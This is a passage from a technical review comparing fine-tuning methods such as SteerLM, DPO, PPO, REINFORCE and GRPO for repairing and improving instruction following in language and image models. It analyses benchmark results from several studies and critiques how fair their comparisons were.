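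After 20 rounds, ALT had increased the number of harmless and very helpful answers by 49% and halved the number of harmful ones. The SteerLM variant did not increase the share of helpful answers, and it became less harmful mostly by refusing questions or giving unrelated answers. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable its text is to a language model, also became very large, a sign that the variant had drifted far from its starting point.

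The variant used two attributes instead of the original SteerLM's seven, and its scores came from GPT-3.5's categories rather than a trained predictor. It also trained repeatedly on its own answers, whereas Dong and colleagues trained mainly on existing conversations and sampled new answers only once. The result is therefore a reason for caution about repeated rounds of this kind, but it isn't a fair test of the published method.

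The lack of a KL penalty cannot be the whole explanation, because ALT also had none on this task. But when Abadal Lloret and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained GPT-2 model to be less toxic, they needed a KL penalty to stop it from producing gibberish. A developer could add their penalty to SteerLM's loss. It uses the KL divergence in the same direction as InstructReplay's penalty.

Words may also work better than codes as labels. On a summarisation task, Abadal Lloret and colleagues replaced special tokens for reward levels with five words from "Horrible" to "Excellent", and the win rate against PPO rose from 36% to 50%. Free-form comments from GPT-3.5 did not help, possibly because they were inconsistent. Castillo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a Pythia model to include requested concepts in its answers. A plain-language instruction steered the model more strongly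 than a SteerLM-style list of features and levels, although they note that the comparison favoured the plain instruction.

### Related methods

In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) also put scores in the prompt and trained with an SFT loss, but they took the scores from several existing reward models. When the prompt requested higher scores, the model's answers scored higher. Because few training answers scored near the top on every reward, they added an online stage. The model answered prompts that requested high scores, and they kept the answers that exceeded a threshold on at least one reward for further training. The full procedure took about a tenth of the GPU time of RLHF with several rewards.

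*Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combines requested scores with DPO. Suppose a judge scores two answers 9 and 8. Ordinary DPO ignores how close the scores are. The new method uses the pair twice, with the first answer as the chosen one when the requested score is 9 and the second when it is 8. A model that ignores the requested score gets one of the two comparisons wrong, so training directly pushes it to use the score. After training, the developer requests a 10. The drawback is that, unlike SteerLM, this method needs DPO's reference model.

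Recent papers more often cite SteerLM for comparison than use it as their main method. Castillo and colleagues use it as a baseline, and *DIAL* (2026) lists it among earlier ways to condition a model on adjustable attributes. *DIAL* trains one small adapter that lets a user set how strongly the model follows an instruction. Because the model serves as its own teacher, *DIAL* seems better suited to adjusting an ability the model still has than to restoring one it has lost.

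### Data, models and typical failures

SteerLM needs answers with quality scores. If the answers are unscored, a predictor model can score them. HelpSteer trained its predictor on about 37,000 rated answers in addition to Open Assistant's ratings. The predictor can be smaller than the main model. Wang and colleagues used a 13-billion-parameter predictor with a 70-billion-parameter main model, and found little benefit in using a larger predictor.

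Once the data is labeled, only the language model has to be in memory, as in offline DPO with saved log-probabilities. In the HelpSteer experiments, SteerLM took 1,536 GPU-hours, compared with 1,024 for plain SFT, between 1,024 and 2,048 for DPO, and 7,168 for RLHF with PPO.

| | SteerLM | SteerLM 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | answers with scores, or answers plus a predictor | the same, plus prompts for sampling new answers |
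| Models during training | language only, after the predictor has labelled the data | language, plus saved probabilities from the prior, the predictor and the model that wrote the samples |
| Typical failure | the requested scores have little effect; the new skill fades because nothing protects it | a damaged prior keeps good answers rare; errors in the predictor distort the target |

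## Which method restored the most in a direct comparison?

DPO restored the most in the closest thing to a direct comparison on a damaged model. *Multi-modal Preference Alignment Remedies Degradation of Visual Instruction Tuning on Language Models* (Li, Lin and Pei, 2024) compares ways to repair LLaVA-1.5-13B, an image model built on the chat model Vicuna-13B. Visual training had lowered the MT-Bench score from Vicuna's 6.57 to 5.99. DPO raised it to 6.73, above the original model, while SteerLM lowered it further, to 5.70. The study did not train a model with RLHF, and it searched for good settings only for DPO.

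### The damaged model and the ratings

LLaVA-1.5's training data already included about 40,000 text conversations alongside the images, yet the model scored lower on MT-Bench than the smaller Vicuna-7B, which scored 6.17. The AlpacaEval win rate fell slightly, from 81.4% to 79.3%. These win rates are measured against text-davinci-003, an older GPT-3 model, and are not corrected for length.

For the repair data, Li and colleagues collected 5,084 prompts about images. Half came from LRV-Instruct, which includes questions about objects that are not in the picture, and half from SciGraphQA, a set of questions about scientific graphs. LLaVA-1.5-13B wrote four answers to each prompt. Google's Gemini Pro then rated every answer from 0 to 4 on the five HelpSteer attributes, giving its reasoning before the scores. Li and colleagues chose Gemini partly because GPT-4 judges several of the tests, and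 a model trained on GPT-4's ratings might have scored well just by matching GPT-4's preferences.

Every prompt included an image. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval contain only text, so any gain on them had to carry over from training on questions about images.

The study compared four methods, including rejection sampling, which keeps the best-rated of several sampled answers and runs SFT on it.

| Method | Answers used for training | Use of Gemini's ratings |
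|---|---|---|
| SFT | one per prompt, not written by LLaVA-1.5 | none |
| SteerLM | LLaVA-1.5's own | scores placed in the prompt |
| Rejection sampling | the best of LLaVA-1.5's four | total score selects the answer |
| DPO | the best of the four and a worse one | total scores select the pair |

For DPO, the rejected answer's total score had to be at least 2 points below the chosen answer's. Two sample ratings in the paper's appendix illustrate the rule. One question asked what in a room might have artistic significance. An answer about sculptures and a boot-shaped lamp scored 4 each for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, while an answer about wooden shoes scored 3 each, so their totals of 12 and 9 are far enough apart to form a pair. Two descriptions of a man running on a beach scored 12 and 11, which is too close. In both cases, Gemini's stated reasons for the higher score included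 the amount of detail.

All four methods trained low-rank adapters on four GPUs.

### Results

The first two score columns are for text and the other four are for images. GPT-4 grades the open-ended answers in MM-Vet and LLaVA-Bench. The POPE questions are about whether an object is in the picture, and MM-Bench is a multiple-choice test.

| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | POPE | MM-Bench |
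|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B (original) | 6.57 | 81.4 | – | – | – | – |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B (damaged) | 5.99 | 79.3 | 36.3 | 73.1 | 0.859 | 67.4 |
| SFT | 5.01 | 50.2 | 36.5 | 63.7 | 0.850 | 65.4 |
| SteerLM | 5.70 | 68.8 | 35.2 | 67.0 | 0.878 | 65.1 |
| Rejection sampling | 6.22 | 74.9 | 38.0 | 70.6 | 0.883 | 67.6 |
| DPO | 6.73 | 86.4 | 41.2 | 79.1 | 0.870 | 66.8 |
| LLaVA-RLHF-13B (existing model) | 6.18 | 81.0 | 37.2 | 76.8 | 0.869 | 60.1 |

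Visual training had lowered the MT-Bench score by 0.58 points. DPO recovered 128% of that loss and rejection sampling 40%, while SFT and SteerLM lowered the score further. On AlpacaEval, rejection sampling lowered the win rate by 4.4 points, about twice the original loss. Of the four methods, only DPO improved the text scores on both MT-Bench and AlpacaEval.

DPO also preserved the model's visual skill. It had the best scores on the two open-ended image tests and lost only 0.6 points on MM-Bench. Rejection sampling did slightly better on POPE and MM-Bench, where answers are short and style matters less.

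### More data, a smaller model and irrelevant images

Li and colleagues repeated the DPO run with different amounts of data. The MT-Bench score rose with the number of pairs and passed Vicuna's before the run used three quarters of them. The paper puts that point at 4,200 pairs, which is less than three quarters of the 6,000 total it gives elsewhere but more than three quarters of a total of 5,084. The full dataset produced the highest score, so more pairs might have helped.

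The pairs also improved a model that had not generated them. After Li and colleagues trained the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B on pairs sampled from the 13-billion-parameter model, its MT-Bench score rose from 5.87 to 6.23, just above the 6.17 of its original model, Vicuna-7B. Its MM-Vet score rose from 30.5 to 39.8. A developer may therefore be able to reuse one set of pairs for several related models.

In another test, Li and colleagues attached a random photograph to each MT-Bench question. LLaVA-1.5 scored 5.92 and the DPO model 6.63, while two other image models, InstructBLIP and BLIP-2, scored 4.73 and 1.93. DPO raised the score with and without the photograph. But adding the photograph lowered the DPO model's score by 0.10 points and LLaVA-1.5's by 0.07, so these scores don't support Li and colleagues' conclusion that DPO made the model more robust to irrelevant images.

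### How fair was the comparison?

The biggest imbalance in the comparison is the learning rate, which was 4 × 10⁻⁴ for SFT, SteerLM and rejection sampling, eight times the 5 × 10⁻⁵ used for DPO. High learning rates tend to increase forgetting, so the three SFT-type methods may have done some avoidable damage. The learning rate cannot fully explain the results, because rejection sampling used the same high rate and still improved on MT-Bench.

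Li and colleagues searched for good DPO settings by training on 1,000 samples and testing on LLaVA-Bench, where the damaged model scored 73.1.

| DPO setting | Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1, summed log-probabilities | 77.4 | 74.4 |
| β = 0.5, summed log-probabilities | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| β = 0.1, averaged log-probabilities | 60.4 | 73.8 |
| β = 0.5, averaged log-probabilities | 59.1 | 74.1 |

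With averaged log-probabilities and the higher learning rate, DPO scored lower than every method in the main comparison, including plain SFT (63.7). Too weak a penalty would explain this, since averaging calls for a much larger β. DPO's lead therefore depended on finding suitable settings, and the paper describes no such search for the other methods.

LLaVA-Bench also appears among the final results, so DPO's 79.1 on that test is probably slightly inflated. The search did not use MT-Bench or AlpacaEval, but GPT-4 judges open-ended answers in all three tests, so settings that score well on one may also score well on the others.

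The choice of tests matters more for instruction following. Li and colleagues did not use IFEval or any other test that checks constraints with a program, so the DPO model might have written fuller answers without getting better at keeping to a word limit or a required format. This is a concern because Gemini rewarded detail in the sample ratings, and GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers when it acts as a judge. In the Apertus experiments, the DPO settings with the highest AlpacaEval scores left IFEval scores lower than they were before DPO.

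Li and colleagues ran each benchmark once. The 1.03-point gap between DPO and SteerLM on MT-Bench is unlikely to be chance. The 0.23-point gain from rejection sampling is less certain, especially since the AlpacaEval score fell.

The SFT result is hard to interpret because the paper gives conflicting sources for the answers. The method description attributes them to Gemini, but the data table's caption attributes them to LRV-Instruct and SciGraphQA. If Gemini wrote them, the result would mean that imitating a stronger model made the damage worse. If they came from the two datasets, the cause could simply be the style of those narrow datasets.

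### Why the study does not rank RLHF

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) built LLaVA-RLHF, the only RLHF model in the results, in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*. They started from Vicuna-13B and aimed to reduce hallucination, meaning statements that the image does not support. Their model was separate from LLaVA-1.5 and was not an attempt to repair it.

Sun and colleagues first ran SFT on their own mixture of 98,000 image conversations and about 122,000 examples from older datasets, many of them yes/no or multiple-choice questions. They then asked crowdworkers to compare pairs of answers to 10,000 prompts, choosing the answer with fewer hallucinations and considering helpfulness only when neither answer had any. The comparisons cost $3,000 in total. Finally, they ran PPO with a KL penalty on about 72,000 prompts.

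Sun and colleagues also gave the reward model human-written captions of the image, which made it less likely to reward invented details. They added a separate penalty for long answers, because RLHF had made the model wordier and wordier answers contained more hallucinations. The DPO training had no length penalty, and that difference alone could put LLaVA-RLHF at a disadvantage on tests whose judge favours longer answers.

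LLaVA-RLHF scores 6.18 on MT-Bench, 0.39 below Vicuna, but Li and colleagues do not give a score for the same model before PPO, so RLHF could have either raised or lowered the score. The MM-Bench comparison does not isolate the effect of RLHF either. Li and colleagues attribute LLaVA-RLHF's lower score (60.1, against 67.4 for LLaVA-1.5) to RLHF, but the two models had different visual training data and different layers connecting the vision encoder to the language model.

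The claim that DPO needed far less data is also weaker than it looks. Li and colleagues compare their 5,000 DPO pairs with more than 80,000 training examples for LLaVA-RLHF, but most of those examples were prompts without preference labels, and only 10,000 were human comparisons. Creating the DPO pairs also required Gemini to rate about 20,000 answers.

The two sets of labels also measured different things. When Gemini rated 500 pairs from the LLaVA-RLHF data, the correlation between its scores and the human preferences was below 0.1. Li and colleagues blame subjective human judgments. Another likely reason is that the crowdworkers had to give hallucination the most weight, while Gemini scored several kinds of quality separately.

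An equal comparison would start from LLaVA-1.5, train a reward model on Gemini's ratings and run PPO on the same 5,084 prompts.

### The label-flipping test

To check the quality of Gemini's ratings, Li and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of the pairs and ran DPO again. If a share f of the labels is wrong, their net signal is 1 − 2f, which is 1 when every label is right and 0 when half are wrong.

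| Pairs flipped | Net label signal | MT-Bench | Gain over damaged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6.73 | 0.74 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 6.35 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0 | 6.26 | 0.27 |
| 75% | −0.5 | 5.99 | 0.00 |

The score fell steadily as the labels got worse, and Li and colleagues rightly take this as evidence that Gemini's ratings were informative. But the model still improved by 0.27 points in the third row, where half of the pairs were flipped and the labels were no better than random. More than a third of DPO's gain may therefore have come from something other than the preferences.

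Averaging the gains in the 25% and 75% rows gives a second estimate of 0.18 points. The label signals in these rows are equally strong and point in opposite directions, so their effects should cancel in the average. By these estimates, between 0.18 and 0.27 points of the gain did not depend on which answer Gemini preferred.

It is not obvious what else could have helped. Training on coin-toss labels is not the same as SFT on the model's own answers, which makes all of them more likely. If both orders of a pair are equally common, its expected DPO loss is

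−½ log σ(m) − ½ log σ(−m),

where m is the margin between the two answers. This is lowest at m = 0, when the trained model ranks the answers exactly as the reference model does. On average, then, random labels give DPO no reason to change that ranking.

Each pair had one fixed label, which the model could partly memorise. Memorising random labels can still make both answers in a pair less likely, as in likelihood displacement. All the answers were in LLaVA-1.5's style of describing images, so making them less likely might have brought back some of Vicuna's older style. This explanation is speculative, and the gain could also be due to chance, since each score comes from a single run on 80 two-turn questions. Repeating the 50% test with several random seeds would show whether the gain is real.

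### What the answers and labels each contributed

The results suggest that training on the model's own answers was much safer than training on answers from another source. Rejection sampling and SFT used the same loss and learning rate, but rejection sampling scored 1.21 points higher on MT-Bench. Shi and colleagues found a similar advantage for a model's own answers in their replay experiments. However, rejection sampling also kept only the best of four answers, so the comparison here mixes two changes. SFT on a randomly chosen answer from LLaVA-1.5 would have separated their effects.

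SteerLM also trained on the model's own answers, with the same ratings and learning rate as rejection sampling, but scored 0.52 points lower. This may be because about 5,000 prompts were too few for LLaVA-1.5 to learn to use the scores, so training on the poor answers made it worse. If SteerLM used all four answers to each prompt, it also made about four times as many updates as rejection sampling at the same high learning rate. The result is stronger evidence against this setup than against SteerLM in general.

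Moving from rejection sampling to DPO added 0.51 points. DPO used rejected answers, but it also had a reference model, a lower learning rate and tuned settings, so we cannot credit the whole difference to the rejected answers. The flipping test gives a rough check on the labels. Based on the estimates above, knowing which answer was better accounts for 0.47 to 0.56 points of the gain.

He, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs*, provide cleaner evidence on rejected answers. They used DPO to train the image model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on several sets of answer pairs, each with rejected answers produced in a different way. Their test, VC-IFEval, uses GPT-4o to judge whether responses meet constraints that depend on an image, such as describing only the people in a street scene.

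| How the rejected answer was written | VC-IFEval |
|---|---|
| No DPO | 57.3 |
| Without seeing the image | 59.3 |
| With a third of the constraints removed from the prompt | 64.4 |
| With two thirds removed | 67.3 |
| With all constraints removed | 68.8 |

The rejected answers therefore mattered a lot. The most useful ones came from prompts with no constraints, so they probably broke more constraints. This supports training a damaged model on pairs in which only the chosen answer does what the prompt asks. Gemini's ratings did not guarantee such pairs, since an answer can lose 2 points for reasons unrelated to a constraint.

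### Later tests of preference training on image models

No later study appears to have repeated the full comparison by Li and colleagues, but two trained image models on preference data and then measured their text-only IFEval scores.

*Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) is the closest to a replication. It trained InternVL2-8B to reason about images with mixed preference optimisation, which combines the DPO loss with an SFT loss on chosen answers and a term based on the quality of each answer on its own. It compared this method with SFT on the same chosen answers. He and colleagues also gave SFT and DPO the same chosen answers, about 10,000 of them written by a larger Qwen model, and the same learning rate and batch size. Their scores below are prompt-level.

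| Model | IFEval before | After SFT | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 52.3 | 53.6 | 56.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.5 | 64.1 | 65.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 46.8 |

In *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026), prompt-level IFEval scores had standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.8 points across training runs with four random seeds. On InternVL2, preference training beat SFT by 2.8 points, which is more than we would expect from such variation. The differences on the other two models are too unclear to rank the methods. On LLaVA-NeXT, SFT scored higher at the prompt level, but DPO scored higher at the instruction level (61.2 against 59.0).

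The InternVL2 result supports the main finding of Li and colleagues on IFEval, a test that a program can score. The model's score rose by 4.1 points even though the training data contained no text-only prompts. *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models* attributes the rise to treating answers that failed to follow instructions as rejected. However, accuracy on MMLU fell from 73.2% to 71.0%. The study has no IFEval score for the language model before visual training, so we cannot say what share of any loss the method recovered.

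SFT did little or no harm to text scores in these two studies, unlike in Li and colleagues' experiments. That makes it more likely that their steep drop from 5.99 to 5.01 was due to the particular answers and learning rate they used.

*M3PO* (Gao, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT, DPO and a simulated form of RLHF on LLaVA-1.5. On its test of visual instruction following, the 13-billion-parameter model rose from 72.1 to 73.5 with SFT, 73.9 with DPO and 74.2 with simulated RLHF. All the tests involved images, so the study did not measure text ability. Still, RLHF's small lead is a reason not to assume that DPO would do better under the same conditions.

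Preference pairs about images may improve answers to text because a model can learn from them while ignoring the image. *mDPO* (2024) describes this problem in multimodal DPO and addresses it by adding pairs in which the question and answer stay the same and only the image changes. Without such pairs, a model may mostly learn which wording and structure raters like, and those lessons apply equally to text prompts. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

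Another option is to use programs to check the model's answers and set the reward. *MM-IFEval-Pro* includes 13,547 training prompts in Chinese and English with constraints that a program can check. Training on these prompts with GRPO improved scores on the paper's own benchmark and on other instruction-following benchmarks. Some of the prompts address a common failure in which the answer is correct but a scoring program cannot extract it. For example, a question about a chart may ask for the word "Answer" followed by a number with two decimal places. One program checks the format and another checks the value, so the model cannot earn full reward with a well-formatted wrong answer.

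### The loss in current image models

Newer image models still follow text instructions less well than comparable language models. In *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation*, Choi, Kim and Kim (2026) extracted the language models from six released image models and compared each with a text-only reference on all 541 IFEval prompts.

| Image model | Prompts only the reference passed | Prompts only the image model passed | Net loss in points |
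|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 43 | 33 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 56 | 27 | 5.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 83 | 40 | 7.9 |
| InternVL3 | 96 | 48 | 8.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 91 | 39 | 9.6 |
| Molmo2-O | 126 | 25 | 18.7 |

These figures are estimates of the damage because the reference is not always the exact model that visual training started from. Typical failures included cutting a 1,200-word essay short and writing "My answer" where the prompt required "My answer is maybe".

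Qwen2.5-VL is 9.6 points below its reference, and the DPO training by He and colleagues raised its prompt-level score by 0.5 points, about a twentieth of that gap. They were trying to improve visual instruction following, so this is not a fair measure of how much DPO could restore, but it does show that preference training on images does not automatically close the gap. Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 still had a gap even though their developers had used reinforcement learning after SFT.

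Choi and colleagues attribute the loss to a change in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. Language models direct much of their attention to one position near the start of the text, called an attention sink. Visual training weakened this sink in some models, and those models lost more on IFEval. Across the six pairs, a small sample, the strength of the sink before visual training predicted the order of the losses almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.97).

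If this account is right, changing answer style may not be enough to repair the most affected models. Choi and colleagues tried to undo the damage by merging the weights of Qwen2.5-VL's language model with those of its text-only reference. None of the seven merging settings recovered the lost IFEval performance, and most lowered it further. They did not try DPO, RLHF or SteerLM, so we don't know whether preference training can restore the sink or make up for its loss.

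*LinguDistill* (2026) uses the original language model as a teacher, without preference labels. A text-only model normally cannot judge an answer about an image, so the method gives the teacher access to the image model's internal representations. It then trains the image model to produce output closer to the teacher's, but only on language-heavy data, which leaves the image model's ability to read documents largely intact. The method recovered lost performance on ARC and HellaSwag. Both are multiple-choice tests, and damaged models can keep their scores on such tests while failing IFEval, so the result does not yet show that this kind of teaching restores instruction following.

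## Which method improves an undamaged model most?

No method does best on every test of undamaged models. In the HelpSteer2 experiments, SteerLM 2.0 scored highest on MT-Bench, DPO on Arena-Hard and PPO on AlpacaEval, but most of the margins were too small to trust. The differences are larger in later studies, where methods that keep sampling new answers during training usually beat DPO trained on a fixed set of preference pairs.

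### DPO, PPO and SteerLM on Llama 3 70B

In *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B with all three methods. They first ran SFT on Daring Anteater, a set of about 100,000 conversations whose answers came mostly from other language models. DPO and PPO started from this SFT model. SteerLM used the same conversations with quality scores added to the prompts.

The methods used the same human ratings, either directly or through a reward model trained on them. The last column gives computing time on machines with eight GPUs each. The DPO and PPO figures exclude the initial SFT, which took another 128 hours.

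| Method | Training answers | Use of the ratings | Machine-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7,221 pairs of rated answers | the more helpful answer is chosen | 128 |
| Iterative DPO | ten new answers to each of 20,000 prompts | the reward model picks the best and worst | 656 |
| PPO | about 8,200 new answers | the reward model's score is the reward | 32 |
| SteerLM 2.0 | ten new answers to each of 20,000 prompts, in two rounds | predicted scores set the target probabilities | 1,184 |

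Iterative DPO training started from the DPO model. Slow, unoptimised text generation took up much of the time for iterative DPO and SteerLM 2.0, so the table overstates how long they would take in practice.

The results below include TruthfulQA, which uses 817 questions to measure how much probability a model gives to true answers. The AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled win rates.

| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | TruthfulQA |
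|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7.96 | 32.9 | 39.6 | 0.603 |
| DPO | 8.04 | 30.7 | 41.8 | 0.632 |
| Iterative DPO | 8.09 | 29.2 | 42.5 | 0.633 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 33.2 | 39.9 | 0.563 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 31.1 | 39.3 | 0.592 |
| SteerLM 2.0 | 8.28 | 29.9 | 39.1 | 0.591 |

On Arena-Hard, the 95% confidence interval is about 40 to 45 for iterative DPO and about 37 to 42 for SFT. The intervals overlap, so iterative DPO's lead could be due to chance. On AlpacaEval, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and PPO beat SFT by only 0.3 points. The widest gap on that test, 4.0 points between PPO and iterative DPO, is about twice its standard error if we treat the two scores as independent.

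Wang and colleagues give no error estimate for MT-Bench, where SteerLM 2.0 led PPO by 0.15 points. They also used MT-Bench to decide which checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) to keep. PPO, for example, had 16 checkpoints, one every four steps. The highest of 16 noisy scores will usually be above the model's average even if training has changed nothing, so the MT-Bench gains are probably inflated. They did not use AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard to choose checkpoints, and SteerLM 2.0 scored slightly below plain SFT on both.

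The team that ran this comparison also developed SteerLM, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. However, the team describes its tuning as best-effort and reports trying five learning rates and five KL penalties for PPO, so it does not seem to have neglected the rival methods.

PPO lowered the model's TruthfulQA score by 0.04. Wang and colleagues suspect that the PPO prompts contained few multiple-choice questions, which let the model drift on that format. A skill gained in further fine-tuning could fade in the same way if the prompts used to repair the model never require it.

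### A larger gain from weaker data

SteerLM helped much more when Wang and colleagues replaced Daring Anteater with Open Assistant, an older crowdsourced dataset. Plain SFT on Open Assistant scored 6.75 on MT-Bench, and SteerLM on the same conversations scored 7.44. Arena-Hard rose from 9.8 to 19.2 and AlpacaEval from 13.9 to 20.9, both gains far larger than the stated errors. With Daring Anteater, the same version of SteerLM gained 0.21 points on MT-Bench and nothing on the other two tests.

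The two comparisons differed in the quality of their data. Open Assistant mixes good and bad answers, so a quality label gives the model information that plain SFT would miss. Most Daring Anteater answers are good, so the label adds little. These results don't show that SteerLM works best on weak models and would therefore suit damaged ones, because the 6.75 model was probably not SteerLM's starting point. Both Open Assistant runs seem to have begun from the same base model, and they took the same computing time.

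The result suggests that scores are worth adding when repairing a damaged model with uneven data. It also suggests that better answers matter more than scores, since SteerLM on Open Assistant (7.44) was still well below plain SFT on Daring Anteater (7.96).

### Why SteerLM did harm in one study and not the other

In the image-model study by Li, Lin and Pei, DPO came first, 1.03 points ahead of SteerLM on MT-Bench, and SteerLM left the damaged model worse than before. In HelpSteer2, SteerLM 2.0 led iterative DPO by 0.19, which is close to a tie, so the two studies conflict less than their rankings suggest. It is harder to explain why SteerLM lowered the score in the first study but not in the second.

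The training data is a likely reason. Li, Lin and Pei used about 5,000 prompts, with answers written by the damaged model itself. The SteerLM model in HelpSteer2 trained on about 100,000 conversations, mostly with answers from strong models. Training on those answers would have done little harm even if the model ignored the scores.

The learning rate probably contributed too. SteerLM's rate was eight times DPO's in the image study, but in HelpSteer2 the two were almost equal, at 10⁻⁷ for SteerLM 2.0 and 9 × 10⁻⁸ for iterative DPO.

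The choice of judge is a weaker explanation. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo instead of the original GPT-4 after finding that 13 of the older model's 30 reference answers for mathematics, coding and reasoning were wrong. The newer judge gives scores about 0.8 points lower on average, but that need not change the ranking. Answer length may have favoured DPO in the image study, but it can't have influenced the HelpSteer2 ranking much, because average answer lengths ranged only from 1,444 to 1,532 characters.

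The starting models also had different amounts of room for improvement. The SFT model in HelpSteer2 already scored close to Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct (8.16), and DPO raised its score by at most 0.13 points. In the image study, DPO raised the damaged model's score by 0.74. Regaining a suppressed ability may be easier than acquiring a new one. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, but poor answers and a high learning rate are enough to explain the harm.

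### DPO against reinforcement learning

The comparison of DPO with PPO goes back to two studies from 2024. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* found that DPO performed worse than PPO, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* separated the effects of the data, the training procedure and the loss. Each study covered only two or three algorithms.

The HelpSteer2 team then ran a second comparison, without SteerLM, in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024). They started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which had already been through preference training, and added REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO. REINFORCE samples four answers to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the other three, so it needs no value model. If the rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 6, the last answer has an advantage of 6 − 2 = 4.

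| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 | 1,729 |
| DPO | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 | 1,502 |
| DPO, weighted by strength of preference | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 | 1,515 |
| PPO | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 | 2,200 |

The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm mattered more than the choice between PPO and DPO. PPO did at least as well as every version of DPO and beat ordinary DPO by 6 points on Arena-Hard, but REINFORCE beat PPO by 26. Wang and colleagues attribute REINFORCE's lead over PPO to errors in PPO's value model. The REINFORCE model also wrote longer answers, but length alone can't explain its lead, since AlpacaEval corrects for length. The researchers again used MT-Bench to choose checkpoints.

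A reinforcement learning result also depends on the reward model. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used the same leave-one-out method on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The model's Arena-Hard score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with a reward model for English, but only to 69.8 with a multilingual one. According to the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), the developers of Bielik, a Polish language model, found that PPO with their own Polish reward model did no better than DPO, and they settled on DPO-Positive.

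These comparisons differ in both the training method and the source of the answers, because the DPO pairs came from other models and the reinforcement learning runs used the model's own new answers. Lanchantin and colleagues separated the two differences by comparing GRPO with online DPO, which also samples new answers at every update, using the same prompts and reward model for both. The table adds their GRPO and Arena-Hard results to the AlpacaEval scores for DPO given earlier.

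| Training of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Online DPO and GRPO both scored far higher than offline DPO. Which of the two did better on Arena-Hard depended on the judge, and their confidence intervals did not overlap under either judge. On mathematics problems with answers that a program could check, online DPO scored 58.7% on MATH-500, GRPO 58.1% and offline DPO 53.7%. Sampling new answers during training therefore seems to matter more than the choice between the two losses.

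In the same experiments, online DPO on chat prompts alone improved the model's chat scores but lowered its MATH-500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. When Lanchantin and colleagues mixed chat and mathematics prompts in each batch, accuracy rose to 57.3%, and the chat scores were slightly higher than after training on chat alone. A developer repairing a fine-tuned model could do the same with prompts from the specialist domain, if they have a way to score the answers.

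### Model size and variants of DPO

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared eight algorithms on Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes, using the same code throughout. It tested the models on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) rather than instruction following, but the main scores required answers in an exact format, so they partly measured compliance. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 62.9% when the scoring program searched its output for the answer, and 10.7% when the program required the exact format.

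The ranking changed with model size. At 1.5 billion parameters, a form of GRPO scored 58.0%, SFT 54.4%, DPO 49.1%, and SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and averages over answer length, 38.7%. At 7 billion, SimPO led with 85.8%, DPO scored 83.9%, and SFT scored 76.4%, barely above the untrained model. Li did not run GRPO at that size, so it is unclear whether it would have kept its lead.

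Li also trained the smaller model five times with each of 20 versions of the DPO loss. None was significantly better than the original after a correction for the number of comparisons, and SimPO was significantly worse. Yang and colleagues found larger differences on Llama 3 8B Instruct, but most favoured DPO. DPO raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 13.5% to 25.1%. Of the eight other published methods they tried, only SimPO beat DPO, by 0.8 points. RDPO came within 0.1 points of DPO, and two methods reached only about 17%. Their own constrained loss reached 26.6%. A developer with limited time would gain more from better data or online sampling than from trying new losses.

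### Instructions that a program can check

None of the chat benchmarks above tests whether a model obeys a word limit. *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on instructions with checkable constraints, starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. To build the training set, one model kept adding constraints to an instruction while another tried to follow it. An instruction stayed in the set only if some attempts passed but not too many, which left 3,625 instructions.

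| Training | Answers per instruction | Usable instructions | IFEval, strict prompt-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 72.64 |
| DPO | 64, sampled once | 20% | 71.53 |
| Rejection sampling | 64, sampled once | 40% | 72.09 |
| Iterative DPO | 8 in each of eight rounds | 18% | 72.64 |
| GRPO with IFDecorator | new answers throughout training | not given | 83.73 |

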